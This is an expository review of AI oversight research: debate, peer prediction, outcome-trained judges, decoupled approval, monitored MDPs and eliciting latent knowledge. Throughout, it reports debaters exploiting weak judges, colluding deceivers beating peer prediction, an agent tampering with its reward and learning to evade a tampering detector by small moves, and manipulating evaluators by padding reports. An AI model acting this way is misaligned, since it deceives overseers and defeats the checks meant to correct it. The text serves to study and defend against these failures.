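Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Debate can evidently improve on a single judge's verdict without removing the incentive to fool that judge.

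### Scoring reports by how well they predict others

*Peer prediction* needs no judge who can recognise the right answer. It scores a report by how much it helps an observer predict what somebody else will report. If A is the report being scored and B is the other person's report, the score is

log P(B | A) − log P(B),

where P(B) is the probability that the observer gives to B in advance, and P(B | A) is its probability after reading A.

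Suppose half of all market reports are sound, and a reviewer who reads one carefully reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. Two careful reviewers then agree if both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Before reading either verdict, an observer thinks the second has a 50% chance of being "sound". If the first reviewer says "sound", the observer raises that chance from 50% to 68%. The first reviewer then scores log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if the second agrees, and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if the second disagrees.

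| What the first reviewer does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reads carefully and reports honestly | 0.07 |
| Tosses a coin | −0.07 |
| Reads carefully and reports the opposite | −0.21 |

Honesty pays best as long as the second reviewer is honest, although nobody ever finds out whether the market report was sound.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this to language models, with a small model as the observer. It relies on a known theorem that honest reporting is an equilibrium when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how reports relate to one another. This means that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. Under the same condition, no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. The paper also proves that something close to this holds when beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and observers from the same varied population.

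In the main experiment, researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had four copies of a similar model answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive, and ranked the answers by peer prediction. Training the first model to prefer the high-ranked answers restored most of its lost accuracy. The model used to produce the rankings had only 135 million parameters, yet its rankings worked better than a seven-billion-parameter LLM judge's verdicts.

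Small observers were better at this than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small model can't work out the answer itself and so depends more on the reports it reads, which means misleading reports harm its predictions more visibly. In one comparison, scores from an observer with half a billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, but the correlation was −0.16 for a seven-billion-parameter observer, so using the larger one would have rewarded mistakes. The researchers recommend testing several observers on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some correct answers.

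It also worked much better in some subjects than others. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. It worked well mostly in subjects where there are already other ways to check answers.

The main danger is that participants may agree for the wrong reasons. Suppose both reviewers, through conspiracy or just a common habit, skip the reading and approve the half of the reports with the most citations. They agree every time, so each scores 0.31 per report, more than four times the score from careful reading. If the observer notices how well one verdict predicts the other, the score rises to log(1/0.5), or 0.69. The theorem does not exclude this, because its model gives each participant one private answer and includes no easy cue that several of them could use instead.

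Qiu and colleagues tested one version of this problem by varying how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a seven-billion-parameter observer, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a smaller observer, honest participants still scored better when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. The researchers regard protection against collusion as an open problem.

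### Judges trained on real outcomes

If some outcomes are available, a developer can use them to train the judge. Freeciv is a strategy game in which players build civilisations over many turns. It displays a running score, but a player who is behind may have made investments that pay off later. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of Freeciv positions. In 26% of the pairs, the position with the higher current score led to the worse final result. The paper calls these pairs *scoreboard traps*.

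A computer can save a game and play on from the same position several times. The researchers did this with the game's built-in computer players and used the average final score as the true value of each position. They then trained a language model with seven billion parameters to read descriptions of two positions and predict which would end better.

To test how much the outcomes mattered, the researchers trained two judges on the same pairs, changing only the labels. The first judge's labels came from the replayed results, and the second's came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. On new scoreboard traps, the first judge was right 61% of the time and the second 39%. Guessing would give 50%, and always trusting the score would give 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol itself was right only 33% of the time, so the second judge had mostly learned GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake, and more labels from that model would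 presumably not have helped. The researchers' main judge, also trained on outcomes, was right 77.5% of the time.

Training an agent with a better judge did not clearly improve its play over the full game. Liu and colleagues used the judge's predictions as rewards, and in the phase of training that began with 80 turns left to play, the agent improved by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for an agent rewarded only for its final score. Over the full game, however, agents averaged 23.4 points with the best combination of the two rewards, 23.2 with the final score alone, 23.3 with the misleading running score, and 21.3 with the judge alone. Early in the game, the judge's predictions barely distinguished good positions from bad, while the running score was still a fairly useful guide.

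The outcomes are hard to get. A company can't save its position, try each of two market strategies several times and average the results. Even in Freeciv, the labels only measure what happens if the built-in players take over, and a better player might do well from a position where those players do badly.

Outcomes can also improve a judge's written instructions, which takes far fewer examples. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used records of AI agents doing tasks such as simulated customer service, along with whether each task had succeeded. An automatic procedure rewrote the judge's *rubric*, or list of criteria, to make its verdicts match the results more closely. The main concern was *false passes*, in which the judge accepts an agent's confident closing message even though, say, the booking never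 went through.

The new rubric had a false-pass rate of 11.5% on the customer-service tasks, compared with 17.3% for a generic one. This is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The evidence is weak because the difference comes from just three cases, and if the two rubrics were equally good, three differing verdicts would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. An advantage of the approach is that people can read the rubric and see what it rewards.

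### When every judge may share the error

In all of these experiments, somebody could check the answers. Elasky and colleagues hope eventually to use debate for research ideas, experiment design and long-term plans, which are much harder to check. On such tasks, judgments may be the only evidence to learn from, and the judges may tend to make the same mistakes because they learned from the same texts or trained in the same profession.

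Adding judges then helps much less than one might expect. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average error of n judges has a standard deviation of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, averaging ten judges' scores reduces it to 0.32, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 0.03. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, ten judges reduce it only to 0.61 and a thousand to 0.55. The judges' disagreements reflect only the part of the error that they don't share, so the average of a thousand scores could look very precise and still be badly wrong.

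Each of the four approaches has trouble making approval track success. A simulator may share the evaluators' misconceptions, and a critic that shares them will not raise the objection that would expose them. Peer prediction can reward participants for agreeing on a mistake. A judge trained on outcomes requires outcome data, which is missing when the only evidence of success is others' judgments.

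One reply is to use judges that are as different as possible. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate after reading it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed several models, but lowered it slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels that used copies of one model. Among the copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, and in the mixed panels the reverse was true. The mixed panels also had varied instructions about each judge's background, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. Different companies' models also learn from much of the same material, which limits how independent they can be.

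Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could break a fuzzy judgment into smaller claims that are easier to check. A reviewer who can't tell whether a research proposal is good may be able to confirm that it ignores an alternative explanation, once the critic points this out. Elasky and colleagues have not tested the idea on fuzzy tasks. It seems promising for faults that are easy to demonstrate, but less so for deciding whether the research is worth doing, where the judges' shared tastes may have the most influence.

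Some fuzzy tasks also have outcomes that arrive late. Other laboratories eventually replicate an experiment's result or fail to, and a developer could train judges on old cases and use them on new ones. The Freeciv judge provides a small test of whether such training carries over. Its accuracy on scoreboard traps fell from 77.5% to 59% under rules it wasn't trained on, still above the 42% of the judge trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions. But the new rules were a much smaller change than moving from finished experiments to a new field of research.

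## Can an agent be built to treat judgments as evidence instead of as the goal?

An *assistance game* has two players, a person and an agent, who share a goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a formal version in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. The agent tries to maximise the person's utility and gets no credit for approval itself. It assigns a probability to each utility function the person might have, and updates those probabilities from what the person says and does. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) that uncertainty about the person's utility encourages an agent to keep its feedback reliable.

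### What a judgment is worth to an uncertain agent

Suppose the research assistant doesn't know whether the company would benefit more from careful reports, which give ranges, or bold ones, which give a single forecast. The right style is worth 10 units per report and the wrong one 4. The assistant thinks each style is equally likely to be right, so either is worth 7 on average.

It can write one report in each style and ask the manager to choose. If the manager picks the better style 80% of the time and chooses the careful report, Bayes' rule gives

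P(careful is better | careful picked) = (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Careful reports are then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 units on average. If the manager picks the bold report instead, bold reports are worth the same amount, so asking gains 1.8 units on each later report.

The assistant could instead pad the careful report with irrelevant citations, knowing that the manager will then pick it 95% of the time whichever style is better. Because that pick is equally likely under both hypotheses, the probability stays at 0.5 and later reports are still worth 7. The uncertain assistant therefore gains nothing from padding, whereas an agent that wanted its careful report to be picked would pad it, because padding raises the chance of that from 50% to 95%.

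This assumes the pick matters only as information. If the manager's pick also settles which style the company will use from then on, the assistant may have a reason to influence it. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that careful reports are better. An honest comparison gets the better style adopted 80% of the time, for an average of 8.8. Padding gets the careful style adopted 95% of the time, for an average of 9.2 by the assistant's estimate. Padding looks better to the assistant whenever it is more than about 83% sure that careful reports are better. An agent that serves someone's utility can therefore still manipulate them if it trusts its own opinion more than theirs.

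A wrong model of the evaluator causes a different failure. Suppose the assistant pads its careful reports out of habit and wrongly believes that padding doesn't affect the manager. Each time a careful report wins, the assistant quadruples its odds that careful reports are better, so after five wins it is 99.9% sure. If bold reports are better, careful reports still win five times in a row 77% of the time, and the company then loses 6 units on every later report. The assistant never tried to win approval, but it had no reason to stop padding because it thought padding made no difference.

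### The forum construction

*Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, a forum post, specifies an agent that treats judgments as evidence, for all computable environments. The agent assumes that the evaluator has a utility function over states and began with some beliefs about the state of the world, but the agent knows neither. It assumes that the evaluator updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws a possible history from them at random, and reports that history's utility as the reward. The agent uses these rewards to learn the utility function, then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility up to a fixed horizon. The agent's own utility depends on the states that actually occur, not on the rewards.

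Suppose the world is in state X or state Y, and the evaluator values one of them at 1 and the other at 0. If the evaluator can see that the state is X, a reward of 1 shows that they like X. If they think X and Y are equally likely, they give a reward of 1 half the time whichever state they like, so the agent learns nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the evaluator well informed. The post conjectures from this that the agent won't try to deceive the evaluator.

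That interest lasts only while the agent is unsure of the utility function. The construction also gives the agent and the evaluator the same observations, so it leaves out cases like the hidden error message, where the agent knows something the evaluator can't see. The post also acknowledges that people don't produce rewards by sampling from their beliefs. The agent assumes they do, so it could misread a real evaluator just as the assistant misread the manager.

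### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues note that inferring a hidden reward in this way also requires accurate estimates of uncertainty, which remain difficult to get from neural networks. Their method, *decoupled approval*, instead changes which action the evaluator judges. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes one, gets the evaluator's judgment of the other, and learns only from that judgment.

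Suppose an agent can do its work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to any score it receives, which deserves 0. It currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press it. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button in half the rounds whichever action it asks about, so the button adds 5 on average to the score for either action. Work then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, and the difference of 1 matches the difference between the scores they deserve.

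The general proof works the same way. The distortion depends on the action taken, and the agent draws the action it asks about independently, so the distortion doesn't favour any answer over another. On average, the update is the same as with undistorted approval.

The proof requires the distortion to add the same amount to every score. If the button added 10 only to approval of pressing it, pressing it would score 5 on average and working would score 1. An assistant that persuaded its manager to value flattery would cause this kind of distortion, because it would raise only the scores of flattering answers. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic distortions break their assumption. They also assume that evaluators can judge an action's long-term consequences. Decoupling protects those judgments from interference but doesn't correct them if they are wrong.

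The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each score as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change a score by pushing the blocks. A program trained on the true rewards gave the approval, without taking tampering into account.

| Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
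| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that tampering can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval did no worse. Much of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval, even without decoupling. The approval agents maximise the score for each action separately, so they have no reason to set up opportunities to tamper later. With a second learning algorithm, tampering was 26% without decoupling and 12% with it. Most of these figures are averages over only two training runs.

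The tampering detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't been trained against it. The agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

A household robot that spills water while its owner is out gets no feedback, but the spill is as bad as if the owner were home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such cases. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a task with many steps, in which an agent sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The paper adds a *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor can have its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and using it can reduce the agent's reward. The agent has to maximise the total reward, including the part it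 never sees.

In one test, the agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 1, and some cells along the way carry a penalty of 10. It sees the reward for a step only if it asks to be monitored on that step, which carries a penalty of 0.2. An agent that counted hidden rewards as zero walked through the penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when about to reach the goal. Another agent learned nothing from steps with hidden rewards and ended up asking for monitoring on every step. The successful agent kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each state, and used that average whenever the reward was hidden. It avoided the penalty cells and, once trained, never asked for monitoring. In effect, it treated the rewards it saw as evidence about a standard that applies whether or not it is monitored.

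Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy in any finite task that meets three conditions: the agent can keep returning to every state, it can see each reward under at least some circumstances, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing.

To deal with other cases, they call two tasks *indistinguishable* if, under every policy, everything the agent can observe has the same probability in both. A task is *solvable* if the same policy is best in every task indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. A task with a hidden reward can still be solvable. For example, if rewards can't exceed 1 and the agent can earn a visible 1 on every step, no hidden reward could be worth pursuing instead. In *hopeless* tasks, the counterpart of hopeless games in partial monitoring, the agent can learn nothing about the rewards.

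### The cost of caution

In an unsolvable task, the agent needs some rule for rewards it can never see. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across the tasks the agent cannot tell apart. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that does this by giving every reward it has never seen the lowest possible value.

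An agent that assumed the worst from the start would never try anything new, so this agent alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, it seeks out rewards it has not yet seen. In the rest, it acts as if any reward still hidden is the worst possible. If an action's reward has stayed hidden in n attempts, the chance of seeing it on the next attempt is, with 95% confidence, at most about 1 − e^(−3/n). This limit is 26% after ten attempts and 3% after a hundred, so the agent looks for the reward less and less.

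Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the agent acts nearly as well as the cautious rule allows on all but a limited number of steps. This limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so a monitor that works only 5% of the time makes the limit 20 times larger than one that always works. Across 48 benchmarks, the agent clearly beat the best earlier method on 43 and matched it on the other five. These benchmarks come from work that focused on solvable tasks, so the results probably reflect better exploration more than caution.

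The researchers tested caution directly on a grid where some cells' rewards are always hidden. The new agent learned to avoid these cells, while the earlier method kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial estimates. But these cells carried a penalty of 10, the largest possible, so caution was bound to help.

In another of their examples, an agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but it can never see what going left leads to. The cautious agent takes the gold even if the treasure is there. Suppose the treasure is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10. Going left is then better on average only if the chance of treasure is above about 92%, so an agent with little idea of that chance loses little by being cautious. If the snake is instead worth −0.1, the threshold falls to about 18%, and refusing to go left could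 be a serious mistake.

An agent may be able to estimate such a chance from similar situations where it can see the rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it saw rewards only in the left half. The task is formally unsolvable because the robot can't rule out, from anything it observes, that plants on the right should stay dry. Its neural network still applied what it had learned on the left, and the robot did almost equally well in both halves.

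When the researchers put cacti in the right half, where watering them carried a hidden penalty, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants. They then trained 500 reward models from different starting points and had the robot prepare for the more pessimistic ones. In a new test with several unfamiliar plants, this cut the watering of one kind to about a fifth, while the robot watered familiar plants slightly more. The size of this effect is uncertain because the original robot's watering of that plant varied enormously between runs. The test measured only how often the robot watered, so it can't show how many unfamiliar plants would die under a cautious robot if they needed water.

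### Learning what reactions mean

Sometimes the agent sees a reaction after every action but doesn't know whether the reaction is good or bad. A smart speaker, for example, may have to learn how a particular user shows annoyance. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) shows how an agent can recover a hidden reward of 0 or 1 from such reactions.

The agent learns a policy π, which chooses actions, together with a decoder ψ, which turns each reaction into a number between 0 and 1. It can't simply maximise the decoded number, because a decoder that reads every reaction as a 1 would be unbeatable. Instead it maximises its advantage over a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random. If reactions depend only on the hidden reward, this advantage equals

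(V(π) − V(bad)) × Δψ,

where V is the average hidden reward and Δψ is how much higher the decoder's average output is after successes than after failures. Any decoder with a positive Δψ therefore ranks policies correctly, even if it often misreads reactions.

The product is also positive if both factors are negative, which happens when an agent reads every reaction backwards and deliberately fails. With ten actions, one of them right, choosing at random succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect agent has an advantage of (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, and a perfectly backwards one has (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the correct reading gives the larger advantage. With two actions, both agents have an advantage of 0.5, and an agent can't tell which of the two it is. The method therefore needs random actions to fail more often than they succeed. Knowing that they do lets the agent work out what the signals mean,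 whereas the assistant had no way to tell whether the specialist's 1s meant high growth or low.

In one experiment, the agent had to name handwritten digits. After each answer, it saw a picture of a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, without knowing which meant success. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for an agent that saw the reward directly.

Reactions often depend on the action as well. If a device shows someone a number and reads their brain activity, the signal reflects both the number they see and whether it is the one they had in mind. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that the original method can fail completely in such cases. The paper's version learns a separate decoder for each action. It compares real pairs of situations and reactions with shuffled pairs to find a yes-or-no factor that links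 them. This finds the hidden reward but not which of its two values means success, so the agent also needs a comparison policy that it knows is right clearly more, or clearly less, than half the time for each action.

Even this version assumes that, for a given action and hidden reward, reactions don't depend on the situation. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a reaction that merely repeated the situation and the action would fit any reward. The hidden reward is also only what the reactions express. If a manager is equally pleased by good reports and padded ones, the agent can learn to recognise pleasure perfectly without learning which reports are good.

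### Truth and what the evaluator would believe

Developers who want an agent that treats judgments as evidence also need to know whether their training has produced one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the people asking can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove a limit on what training can guarantee.

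They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the agent itself thinks most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful. But if an agent has enough ability and information to work out the answer, its honest answers are also truthful, so rewarding correct answers rewards honesty too.

An agent rewarded by an evaluator may learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*. They prove that if, during training, the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Their result covers almost all environments in which the agent's answers affect only its reward. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect.

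The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and developers train a model only on programs the engineer can judge reliably. After training, the model receives a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

| Program | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
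| Correct, in training | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug, in training | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Subtle bug, after training | correct | faulty | correct |

The proof compares an agent whose goal is to match the truth with one whose goal is to match the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so both agents give the same answers there and earn full reward. In any situation where the evaluator would be wrong, the second agent gives the wrong answer. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help, because the two agents agree on all of them. Better evaluators, such as those helped by a critic, would reduce the number of situations in which the agents differ, but the theorem still holds if even one remains.

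### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training can't guarantee an honest model, not that it is likely to produce a simulator. A method that produced an honest model in 999 runs out of 1,000 would still not guarantee one. The result applies to training that is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well, which Friedl and colleagues define as training that, for all the developers know, might produce either agent. This definition already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that a simulator is always among the agents that do equally well.

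The paper's abstract goes further and claims that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. But a learning algorithm might consistently favour one of two agents that behave identically in training, for instance because one is simpler. The theorem would not apply to developers who knew their algorithm favoured honest agents.

It is unclear which agent such a bias would favour. A full simulator has to work out both whether a program is faulty and whether the engineer would notice, which is more work than finding the fault alone. But a model could learn only the engineer's checks, which might be simpler than understanding the program. The watering robot's network generalised correctly to ordinary plants in the unmonitored half of the room but incorrectly to cacti. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments to test whether honesty carries over from questions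 that evaluators can check to harder ones.

Developers could also look inside the model, since two models that give the same answers may compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using this kind of inspection to provide feedback, but caution that AI systems may not have beliefs that people can read. Existing tools are not yet reliable enough for this, as Wen and colleagues' test of a probe on programs written by a model trained with RLHF showed. An honest answer is hard even to define if the model's concepts don't match people's, a case the theorem does not cover.

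Training a model against a dishonesty detector might also teach it to evade the detector, as happened with the agent that moved its blocks a little at a time. Developers could reduce this risk by using the detector only to decide which finished models to release. But if they kept training new models until one passed, they would still be selecting, to some degree, for models that evade the detector.
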